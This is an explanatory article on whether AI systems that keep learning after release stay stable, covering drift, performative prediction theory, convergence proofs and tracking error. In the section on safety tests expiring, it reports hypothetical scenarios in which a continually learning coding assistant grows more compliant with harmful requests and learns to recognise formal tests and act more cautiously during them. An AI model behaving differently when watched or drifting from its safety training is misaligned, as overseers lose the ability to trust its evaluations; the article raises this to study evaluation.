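# Can AI systems that keep learning in deployment stay stable?

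## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning, and to be stable

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system's release, so the system in use differs from the one its developer first tested. Some recommender systems, ride-matching services and coding tools already learn this way, and chatbots that keep notes between conversations do so in a weaker sense. Whether such systems stay stable depends partly on how they update and partly on the world that supplies their data, which changes both independently of the systems and because of what they do. It also depends on what "stable" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different properties.

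### Two life cycles

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) compares two life cycles for an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. In the usual cycle, developers train CodeBot on code repositories up to some date, freeze its weights (the numbers that store what a neural network has learned), test it and release it. Users work with that tested version for months, until the developers collect feedback and train, test and release a second version. In the other cycle, CodeBot's weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. It keeps learning indefinitely after release, so its weights at month six differ from those at month one and from those that were tested.

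Many real systems fall between these two. According to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), the developer of Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, retrains it on users' reactions in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, which is much slower than updating it after every keystroke but much faster than releasing a new version every few months.

A deployed system can also change without any change to its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, classify systems by where they store what they learn. A system can store it in the context, which is the text of the current session and is lost when the session ends. It can also use an external store that it writes to and reads from later, such as a chatbot's memory, or it can update its weights. In their notation, a system has an internal state z and draws its answer to an input x from a distribution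 p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so the same input always produces the same distribution of answers. If z depends on past use, the same product can behave differently for two users.

Where a system stores what it learns affects how easily it can be repaired. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody has a reliable method for removing one learned pattern from a set of weights. Stored memory can still do harm. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tests in six domains for systems that carry experience forward in context, retrieved memories or notepads, found that accumulated material often made performance worse through stale beliefs and false generalisations.

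The reward signal, the score that learning is meant to raise, can also change. A company may start counting completed purchases instead of clicks, or a regulator may add a constraint. The same update rule then trains the system toward different behavior, and past scores are no longer comparable with present ones.

### How the data change

A distribution shift is a change in the statistical pattern of the data a system encounters. The joint distribution of the input x and the outcome y to be predicted factors in two ways: p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives three kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed while another changes.

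If p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not, the inputs have shifted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night, when the images are darker but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.

If p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not, the outcome frequencies have shifted. Suppose a word appears in 60% of spam messages and 10% of legitimate ones. When a tenth of all mail is spam, a message with that word is spam with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. When half of all mail is spam, the probability rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. A filter that was correct to let the message through before would now be making a mistake, even though the word is still as common in each kind of mail as it was.

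The relation between input and outcome, p(y | x), can change while the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same. For example, after developers retire a function from a software library, the same half-written line of code needs a different completion.

These three categories describe a shift without specifying its cause. Outside drift would have happened without the system. Feedback-induced shift, which the research literature calls performativity, comes from the system's own outputs. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives hospital examples of both. The ageing of the population is outside drift. Feedback can change the inputs, as when a triage model alters which patients arrive and when. It can also change the relation between input and outcome, as when a prediction of readmission triggers follow-up care that prevents the readmission and makes the prediction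 wrong. A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it forecasts. For example, a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the forecast is recorded as correct.

Retraining more often is a natural remedy for drift that comes from outside the system. When the system's own predictions cause the drift, each new model changes the data again, and faster retraining may only make the system react to changes it caused. The two kinds of drift look alike in a stream of data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary drift detectors detect a change but not its cause, and proposes an intervention to tell the two apart. For part of the traffic, the method replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, which assigns one label to some regions of the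 input space and the other label to the rest, and swaps the labels after a fixed number of cases. If cases then become more or less common in a region according to the label it received, the predictions are influencing the data. In simulations without feedback, the method raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs. It also tended to miss weak feedback when the periods between swaps were short. The method requires an operator to issue deliberately arbitrary predictions, which is tolerable for film recommendations but hardly so for triage.

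### Four meanings of "stable"

In research on neural networks, stability usually means that old abilities survive new training. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) uses the word this way in the term "stability gap". The loss of old abilities when a network trains on new data is called catastrophic forgetting.

A system may also need to keep its plasticity, the ability to learn something new, which can decline over long training. Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats forgetting and loss of plasticity as interference in opposite directions. In forgetting, learning later tasks damages what the system learned from earlier ones, while in loss of plasticity, earlier learning obstructs later learning. A frozen model doesn't forget what it has learned, but it has no plasticity.

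In control theory and the study of feedback, stability is a property of the update process. A stable process may settle, so that further updates no longer change the model, or it may closely track a moving target. Oscillation and runaway growth are forms of instability. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model.

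A system that keeps learning can settle on a worse outcome than another it could have reached. In an invented example, a recommender can promote genre A or genre B, and users come to like what they often see. When users are used to A, 50% click on A and 30% click on an occasional B. When they are used to B, 70% click on B and 40% click on an occasional A. A recommender that starts with A collects data in which A gets more clicks, so it retrains and promotes A again. It stays at 50% clicks, although it would get 70% if users were used to B. A recommender that starts with B stays with B for the same reason, so the outcome depends only on the starting point. Pacchiardi and colleagues raise the same possibility for general-purpose systems, which may converge to harmless behaviour in every trial run but to other behaviour after some rare sequence of inputs.

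Finally, stability can mean that behaviour stays within a specification, a written statement of what the system must, may and must not do, even as the system's internals change. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes automated statistical analysts that propose changes to their own settings and even write new decision rules. A validation procedure freezes each proposed update, simulates fresh data with no effect to find, and holds the rate of false discoveries to a fixed limit. Such an analyst can keep changing indefinitely and still stay within the limit. The method requires scenarios that can be simulated, which is easier for a statistical test than for a conversation.

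The reverse case is more troubling. CodeBot could be stable in every other sense, keeping its programming skill, continuing to learn new libraries, and making smaller and smaller updates. Over the same period, it could become slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests, which is the change its testers cared about.

### The case for learning after release

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They write about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a reward for its actions, and start from Abel and colleagues' definition that a problem calls for continual learning if "the best agents never stop learning". Whether the best agents ever stop depends on what they can represent and compute. A program that has provably solved checkers has nothing left to learn. But most deployed systems are far smaller than the world they act in,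 so no policy available to them is best in every situation, and a system that settles on one performs worse than it could if it kept learning.

The paper names four sources of change after release. The system's own actions change what it encounters next, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. Its surroundings also change on their own, through seasons, worn hardware or new regulation. People revise what they want the system to be rewarded for. And it encounters situations that its training left out, since no finite training phase can cover everything. If a usable reward signal is also still available after release, the paper calls the setting "measurable deployment" and argues that there is little reason to ignore the signal.

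The supporting evidence includes a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, where a fixed controller failed and a continual learner kept its performance. Earlier work by Sutton and colleagues found that tracking could beat convergence even in an unchanging environment if the learner saw only part of the relevant state. The paper also cites gains at Cursor and at the ride-hailing company Lyft.

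I think most readers would find the paper's conclusion stronger than its argument on one point. The paper accepts periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule and objects only that people decide when it happens. The four sources of change show that a fixed policy will become outdated, but not that updates should bypass human review. The argument also depends on a reward that can be trusted, and a system can raise the example rewards (click-through rates, revenue, accepted suggestions) by changing its users.

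### The case for worry: test results expire

A safety test result applies to the version of the system that was tested. If CodeBot is frozen, the result holds until the next release. If it keeps learning, the result becomes less reliable over time, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. As security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, it gets better at exploiting them. When users push back on refusals, most of them legitimate users, updates that reward satisfaction make it less likely to refuse. It may also learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously during one. Safety training isn't protected from these changes, because it is stored in the same weights that the updates modify. Constant retesting only partly solves the problem, because the tests can become training material.

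These are scenarios rather than measurements, and Barez wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. He lists bounds on drift and logs of updates among the possible responses, none of them fully developed. The underlying concern does not depend on frontier models, however. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a field study of one deployed agent, found that performance changed outside the recorded production releases, so a list of version numbers would have made the agent look more stable than it was. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed evaluation framework, addresses this kind of problem by giving each piece of evidence a validity period, which ends on a set date or when something the evidence depends on changes, whichever comes first.

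Behdin and colleagues answer that fixed policies also degrade, and can do so dangerously. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether an operator would notice degradation sooner in a fixed policy or in one that keeps learning.

### How hard is continual learning?

Researchers and commentators disagreed sharply in 2025 and 2026 about how hard continual learning would be and whether it deserved attention. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, traces the debate. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that it might be less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert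 of the Allen Institute for AI thought the subject a distraction, since further scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) replied in effect that the laboratories' own conduct was a reason to doubt the optimists, since there would be little sense in training models to use web browsers and spreadsheets one skill at a time if a human-like learner were close.

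Part of the disagreement is over what counts as continual learning. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will provide useful continual learning during 2026 and 2027. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that real understanding has to be in the weights, and that a model trained without any linear algebra could not build on the subject from textbooks placed in its context.

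The technical evidence is also mixed. Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and pretraining have already reduced forgetting and loss of plasticity, and that the unsolved problem is cumulative learning, where each task makes the next one easier. Transformer, however, mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but he has co-founded a company based on that claim. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reporting on a research seminar at Dagstuhl, still wanted systematic studies of when scale is enough. In November 2026, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* described a preprint in which a model edited its own weights and raised its accuracy on unseen maths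 problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including starting points that nobody has tried, which no amount of testing can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that one pair of runs that diverge from almost identical starts can reveal chaotic behaviour, but finding no such pair in any number of runs does not rule out chaos in untested cases. But a theorem's assumptions may not hold in deployment. Standard convergence proofs in reinforcement learning require the current state to contain everything relevant to the future, and a deployed system rarely has access to that much information.

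Experiments can establish causes if they compare the right things. *DelegateEval* (2026) calls for testing the versions before and after an update on the same independent tasks, because an update alone does not show learning, and it does not credit the system with gains that came from extra human labour. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and similar machines, criticises a test that started a separate copy from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for each adaptation. That test shows that the model can adapt, but showing that it retains what it learned requires following a single evolving system through successive tasks and retesting its earlier abilities.

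Field observation involves real users and real feedback, which experiments usually lack, but it is poor at isolating causes. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, the agent's improvement showed in its review scores only after the analysts corrected for changes in who reviewed its work. Consistent with the corrected scores, the burden of interview-related support tickets declined relative to both another category of ticket and the estimated number of interviews. The study does not claim that the evaluation programme caused the improvement.

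A log can show which version of the system acted, on what input, and what followed, but it doesn't directly show what a different action would have led to. Estimating that requires further assumptions and usually a record of the propensity, the probability with which the system chose the action it took. Such details have to be recorded at the time. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), information about failures and operating conditions may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the beginning.

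## Theory: one learner retrained on data it has influenced

The simplest feedback loop has a single learner and a world that reacts only to the model currently in use. An operator fits a model, deploys it, collects the resulting data, fits a new model to it, and repeats. Whether the loop settles depends mainly on how strongly the model affects the data.

### The map from model to data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its standard form. In it, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and z for one data point, usually some inputs together with an outcome. Each z comes from D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying model θ, rather than from a fixed distribution as in ordinary statistics. The operator doesn't know the map D in advance and learns about it only by deploying models and looking at the data that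 follow.

For example, a bank's model of default risk changes its own data when the bank charges borrowers with high predicted risk a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. The basic theory assumes that the distribution of data depends only on the currently deployed model, so earlier models have no lasting effect and there is no outside drift.

A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on data point z. Retraining is then the update

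θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θₜ).

This update leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, since no other model would fit the data from that model's deployment better. A performatively optimal model minimises the performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data from its own deployment. To check optimality, the operator therefore has to let the data change with each candidate instead of comparing all candidates on the same data.

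### When retraining settles

One of the three quantities in the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues is sensitivity, ε, which limits how far the data distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. The theorem measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. In the paper's loan example, applicants can change some of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, with effort that grows with the square of the change. Their best response is to move each of these features by ε times the weight the model gives it, so ε is large when applicants can easily change their features to game the model.

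Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as a data point or the parameters change. Strong convexity, γ, means that the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, so it has only one lowest point.

These quantities combine in a short chain. Take two models that lie a distance of 1 apart. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, a change of εβ in its slope moves the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. One round of retraining has therefore turned a distance of 1 into a distance of at most

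ρ = εβ/γ.

If ρ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two models closer together by a fixed factor. Repeated retraining therefore leads to the same stable model from every starting point. The recommender in the previous section stayed with whichever genre it started with, so it has two stable models and cannot meet this condition. A smaller ρ also makes convergence faster. At ρ = 0.5, ten retrainings shrink the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold, while at ρ = 0.99 the same reduction can take almost 700 retrainings.

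The theorem assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution D(θₜ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on finite samples reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there, but their proof requires ρ below 1/2 and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

They also prove that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In their counterexample for strong convexity, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to yθ. For a given y, this loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at an end of the range. A positive outcome sends the next model to −1, which makes the outcome negative and sends the following model to 1. Unless it starts at exactly 0, retraining alternates between the two ends forever, however small ε is.

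The smoothness condition rules out a similar failure. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between θ and a target, which is −1 when the data point is positive and 1 when it is negative. This loss has enough curvature, but a tiny shift in the data across zero flips the target between −1 and 1, and retraining again alternates. Scoring rules with a built-in threshold can behave like this.

The remaining condition is that the feedback is weak enough. If the outcome is always exactly minus the prediction and the loss is the squared error, then ρ = 1 and each retraining flips the sign of the model, for example from 0.3 to −0.3 and back. A loop with ρ above 1 may still settle, because the condition covers the worst case for a given ε, β and γ.

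### A stable model need not be the best one

A biased-coin example in the same paper shows that stability and optimality are different. Each case has a feature X, equal to 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The loss is the squared error.

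The best fit to the data from model θ is μ + εθ, so the stable model is μ/(1 − ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. When the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 75%, heads comes up 75% of the time, so the operator finds nothing to correct.

The performative risk of the coin is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. This optimal model predicts heads with a probability of 83% in cases where heads comes up only 77% of the time. But its more extreme predictions also push the coin further from 50:50, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This more than makes up for the error, so the average loss is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. The optimal model isn't stable, however. An operator who retrained on its data would get θ = 0.27 next, and further retraining would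 bring θ back to the stable value of 0.25.

The difference is small in this example, but it is large in a variant where the coin has no bias of its own (μ = 0), ε is raised to 0.8, and θ can range from −1/2 to 1/2. Each retraining now multiplies θ by 0.8, and the loop converges to θ = 0, a model that predicts 50% for every case. But the performative risk is now 1/4 − 0.6θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so the loop has converged to the worst available model, with a loss of 0.25. A model with θ = 1/2 has a loss of 0.10. It predicts every outcome with certainty and is right 90% of the time, because its prediction raises the probability of that outcome to 90%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites earlier proofs that stable solutions can maximise the performative risk in this way.

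Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal models. If the loss changes by at most K when a data point moves by one unit, every stable model lies within 2Kε/γ of every optimal one. A stable model is therefore a good approximation to an optimal one when feedback is weak and the loss is sharply curved. When feedback is strong, the bound still holds but may be too loose to be useful.

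The optimal model is also much harder to find and verify than a stable one. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, an operator can confirm that a model is stable by deploying it once and refitting. To confirm that it is optimal, the operator would have to know how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

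The lowest performative risk is also not always what an operator should want. The optimal coin model gets its advantage by making outcomes more predictable, and a credit model could do the same by driving risky borrowers into certain default. By contrast, the school district in the survey's example predicts which pupils will fail to graduate so that it can help them, and it wants those predictions to turn out wrong.

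### When no stable model exists

In the examples so far, the data change gradually with the model, but many decisions use a cutoff. In Wisconsin public schools, pupils qualify for extra help if their predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo report that the chance of graduation jumps at that point. With a jump like this, no finite ε limits how sharply the data respond to the model, and there may be no stable model.

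In a minimal example, a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The loss is again the squared error. If the operator deploys θ = 0, the outcome is 1, so the best fit to the latest data is θ = 1. Deploying θ = 1 makes the outcome 0, so the best fit becomes θ = 0. Retraining on the latest data therefore alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and every model in the sequence has the largest possible error. No other value of θ is stable either, because each one leads to an outcome of 0 or 1 that a different prediction would fit better.

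Now let the operator fit each model to all the data gathered so far. With squared error, the best fit is the average of the past outcomes. Starting from 0, the models are

0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

Every second model is exactly 1/2, and the models in between get closer and closer to it. The outcomes still alternate between 1 and 0, but each new outcome is a smaller share of the data and eventually barely changes the model. The loss settles near 1/4, the lowest performative risk in this example. The prediction 1/2 is still not a stable model, because it produces the outcome 1, and an operator who went back to fitting only the latest data would move straight to θ = 1.

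### Stable mixtures

The improvement in the last example is a case of a general result that uses regret, which is a learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Over 100 rounds of the example, the operator who fits the latest data has a total loss of 100. Half of the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so the best fixed prediction in hindsight is 1/2, with a total loss of 25, and this operator's regret is 75. An operator who fits all past data has a total loss of about 27.5 and a regret of about 2.5. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever data arrive, so its regret per round goes to zero.

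Farina and Perdomo proved that any such algorithm leads to a form of stability for a mixture of its models. The operator keeps the models from T rounds and picks one at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. This mixture is stable up to a gap of at most the regret divided by T. In the example, the gap after 100 rounds is about 0.025.

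The proof compares the deployed models with an arbitrary fixed rival. The no-regret guarantee limits the sum, over all rounds, of the deployed model's loss minus the rival's loss on the data that arrived. Stability concerns the average loss over the whole distribution D(θₜ), but the operator saw only a sample from it. Because the algorithm fixed θₜ before the sample arrived, the difference between the sample and the average is due to chance and has a mean of zero given everything that happened earlier. These chance terms therefore cancel in expectation, so the expected difference in loss, averaged over the T rounds, is at most the regret divided by T.

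The argument needs no assumption about how the data react to the model. Regret bounds hold even against an opponent who sees each model and then chooses data to make it perform badly, and data that react to predictions can be no worse than that. This is a large advance on the condition ρ < 1, since it covers strong feedback and cutoffs. It also applies to ordinary methods such as online gradient descent, which takes a small step against the slope of the latest loss. With suitable step sizes, its gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses and to (log T)/T for strongly convex ones.

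The theorem guarantees stability, but not a low loss. In the coin example, the result is stable even though it converged to the worst available model. Farina and Perdomo list it as an open problem to determine when stable solutions are also good. The definition evaluates the rival on the data that the deployed models produced. If the operator had deployed the rival instead, the data would have been different, and the rival might have done much better.

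The theorem also allows the models to keep changing indefinitely, as long as no fixed model beats them on average. To get the theorem's guarantee, an operator has to randomise over the whole collection of models, but operators normally keep only the newest one. With randomising, two people with identical records may also receive different predictions, which a lender or hospital may have trouble defending.

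Finally, the loss must be convex. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4. The same result follows if the outcome z always equals the prediction θ and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which is highest when the prediction is correct. Every deployed model then has the maximum loss, and at least one of the constant predictions 0 and 1 would have had an average loss at least 1/4 lower on the same data. This loss is artificial, but a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights either, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the systems that worry people most.

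The result also extends to settings where the data depend on past models as well as the current one. A listener's taste on a music platform, for example, depends on years of recommendations. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj modelled this by letting the data in each round mix the previous round's distribution with the response to the current model. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend on all past models in any way, and prove that a no-regret sequence does about as well as any fixed model would have done on the data that occurred. This generality weakens the guarantee, because the comparison leaves out the data that other models would have produced. If a platform has slowly taught its listeners to like a single genre, a sequence of models that predicts this taste well counts as stable, regardless of what listeners would have liked under different recommendations.

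### Finding one stable model, or a mixture with few deployments

If the data react continuously and the parameters stay within a bounded region, a single stable model exists for a convex loss, even when ρ is above 1. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding it is PPAD-hard even when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method, and a PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as any in the class. The best-known problem in PPAD is computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

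The proof takes any continuous map T from the parameter region into itself and sets up the data so that retraining moves a model x a small fraction of the way towards T(x). Retraining leaves x unchanged exactly when T(x) = x, so any stable model is a fixed point of T, and finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. This is true even though each retraining barely changes the model, and the smaller the fraction, the closer ρ is to 1. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift as a linear function of the parameters plus a constant.

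The problem becomes hard at a value of ρ above 1 that depends on the accuracy required. If the error in stability can be at most 0.0001, some cases are hard even with ρ no higher than about 1.007. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for ρ much closer to 1. They also prove, without any unproved assumption about PPAD, that an algorithm that learns about the world only by submitting a model and receiving the retrained one needs, in the worst case, a number of submissions that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

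These results concern worst cases, and an operator's actual problem may well be easier. But they rule out a retraining schedule that would find a single stable model whenever one exists. A mixture of models avoids this obstacle because it doesn't require any one model to be stable.

Finding a mixture can require an operator to deploy many models. To reach a gap of g with a convex loss, the no-regret method needs on the order of 1/g² deployments, or a million for g = 0.001. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments to about d·log(1/g), where d is the number of parameters. For d = 10 and g = 0.001, this is roughly 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

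Their method deploys a model and uses the resulting data to estimate the slope of its average loss. The slope shows which part of the parameter region the model already matches or beats, so the method discards that part and chooses its next model from the rest. When almost nothing remains, it computes how often the mixture should use each of the models it has tried. For gaps of 1/d or smaller, no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer deployments in the worst case.

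The number of deployments still grows with the number of parameters, d. A scorecard with ten weights could become stable within a few years of ordinary releases, but a network with a billion parameters would need billions of deployments. The no-regret bound for gradient descent does not depend directly on d, so the older method may need fewer deployments when the model is large and the gap is moderate.

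The same paper shows that if the loss and the data meet the original theory's conditions with ρ at most 1, the average of the parameters in one of these mixtures is itself a stable model. This includes the borderline case ρ = 1, where the earlier retraining theorem gave no guarantee.

### Strong feedback and a signal independent of the model

Another way to handle strong feedback is to assume more about what determines the outcome. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that the average outcome for a case is a·signal + b·prediction. The signal is the part that the model does not influence, such as a video's quality, and a is its strength. The feedback strength, b, is how much the prediction changes the outcome, for example because a platform shows videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently.

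The operator minimises the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction. Take one case and call its average outcome under the old model m. The best new prediction v minimises (v − m)² + δv². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(v − m) + 2δv = 0, so v = m/(1 + δ). Substituting for m gives the update

new model = (a·signal + b·old model)/(1 + δ).

The coin from earlier follows the same rule, with a·signal = 0.2, b = 0.2 and no penalty. Setting the new model equal to the old one gives the resting point, a/(1 + δ − b) times the signal. Each retraining multiplies the model's distance from that point by b/(1 + δ), so the loop converges if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The following runs use a = 0.5, start from a model that predicts 0 for everything, and show the model as a multiple of the signal.

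| Feedback b | Penalty δ | After 1 retraining | After 3 | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 2.23 | 2.47 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.38 | 56.7 | 3,324 | none (diverges) |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

With b = 1.5 and no penalty, raising the predictions raises the outcomes by even more, so the predictions grow without limit. A penalty of δ = 1 halves every update and makes the loop converge. Such penalties normally keep a model from fitting noise in a small sample, but here the penalty weakens the feedback and would be necessary even with unlimited data.

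Unsurprisingly, a penalty can force convergence, since it adds curvature to the loss and so lowers ρ. Hardt's contribution is to identify what the loop converges to. However large b is, a large enough penalty makes it converge to a positive multiple of the signal, so a platform that only needs to rank its videos ends up ranking them by quality. In his illustration, a click depends 90% on the display ranking and only 10% on the item's quality, and repeated retraining still settles on quality. With b = 0.9 and no penalty, each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 retrainings to remove nine tenths of the original error. That is about two days for a system that retrains every two hours, and about two decades for one that retrains yearly.

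However, only the penalty keeps the model at this resting point, which is not stable under the original loss. In the last row of the table, the model predicts 1.0 times the signal, while the outcomes average 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 times the signal, so the model stays wrong by a factor of two. If the operator removed the penalty and retrained, the next two models would predict 2.0 and 3.5 times the signal, and the divergence would resume.

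The original loss has only one stable model, at a/(1 − b) = −1.0 times the signal. It predicts that the best videos will do worst, and the feedback makes this come true, since 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0. The penalised loop ends up with a model of the opposite sign. That is welcome for a video platform, but it bears out a warning by Anagnostides and colleagues that forcing ρ below 1 with extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. A bank that needs correct default probabilities, not just a correct ranking of applicants, could not use the penalised predictions without converting them. Hardt gives a formula for converting them into the stable model of the original loss. The formula requires the value of b, and a later section discusses how to estimate b from successive models.

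If only the ranking matters, the operator can rescale the model to a fixed size after each retraining instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that the rescaled model converges to the direction of the signal for any positive b, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. Convergence is slower when the feedback is stronger relative to the signal.

The whole result depends on there being a signal. If a = 0, the penalised loop shrinks the model until it predicts 0 for everything, and the rescaled model keeps whatever direction it had at the start. An observer who saw that the rescaled model was not changing might wrongly conclude that it had learned something real about the videos.

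Hardt also analyses values of b that vary between cases. Retraining still converges if the penalty is large enough for the strongest feedback, but the predictions may no longer rank items by quality. Suppose one video has a quality of 1.0 and another 0.8, with a = 0.5 and δ = 1. Prominent display has no effect on the better video (b = 0) and a large effect on the other (b = 1.2), perhaps because its title is sensational. The predictions settle at 0.5/2 = 0.25 for the better video and 0.4/0.8 = 0.50 for the worse one. Such differences seem likely on real platforms, so the claim that retraining recovers quality is safest where display affects all items about equally.

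The theory also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, though the proportions can vary. If a recommender stops showing some videos, it gets no new watch times for them, so retraining can't correct its predictions about them.

The hardness result is consistent with all of this, because the hard cases have many parameters that affect one another within a bounded region. In Hardt's basic model, the feedback acts on each case separately and the predictions are unbounded, so simple algebra gives the resting point.

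Hardt's update also allows the signal and the feedback to change from round to round. If the penalty keeps |b|/(1 + δ) below some fixed number less than 1 in every round, two systems with different starting models still converge towards each other, though not necessarily to a fixed model. If the changes repeat in a cycle, such as the seasons, the models end up following a cycle of the same length. If the changes are irregular, the models may never settle.

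## Theory: following a world that drifts, and the lessons of adaptive control

A model that never settles can still be useful if it stays close to a moving target. Engineers call this tracking. Its accuracy has a limit that extra data can't remove, because old observations describe a target that has since moved.

### The cost of tracking

In the simplest case, the target is a single number, such as the average delivery time in a city. In each round, a learner observes the target plus random noise of variance r and moves its estimate a fraction η of the way towards that observation. The target then takes a random step of variance q. The learner does not influence these steps, so all of the drift is outside drift.

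One round turns an error e (the estimate minus the target) into

(1 − η)e + η·noise − step.

The terms are independent, so their variances add. In the long run the expected squared error V is the same from one round to the next, which means that V = (1 − η)²V + η²r + q. Solving for V gives

V = (η²r + q)/(2η − η²).

The formula holds for η between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots so far that the error grows. For r = 1 and q = 0.01, the errors are as follows.

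| Fraction η | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.01 |

Raising η helps the estimate keep up with the target but also makes it noisier. For small η, the error is roughly ηr/2 + q/(2η), which is lowest near η = √(q/r). The best η therefore depends on how fast the target moves, and roughly doubles if q is four times as large.

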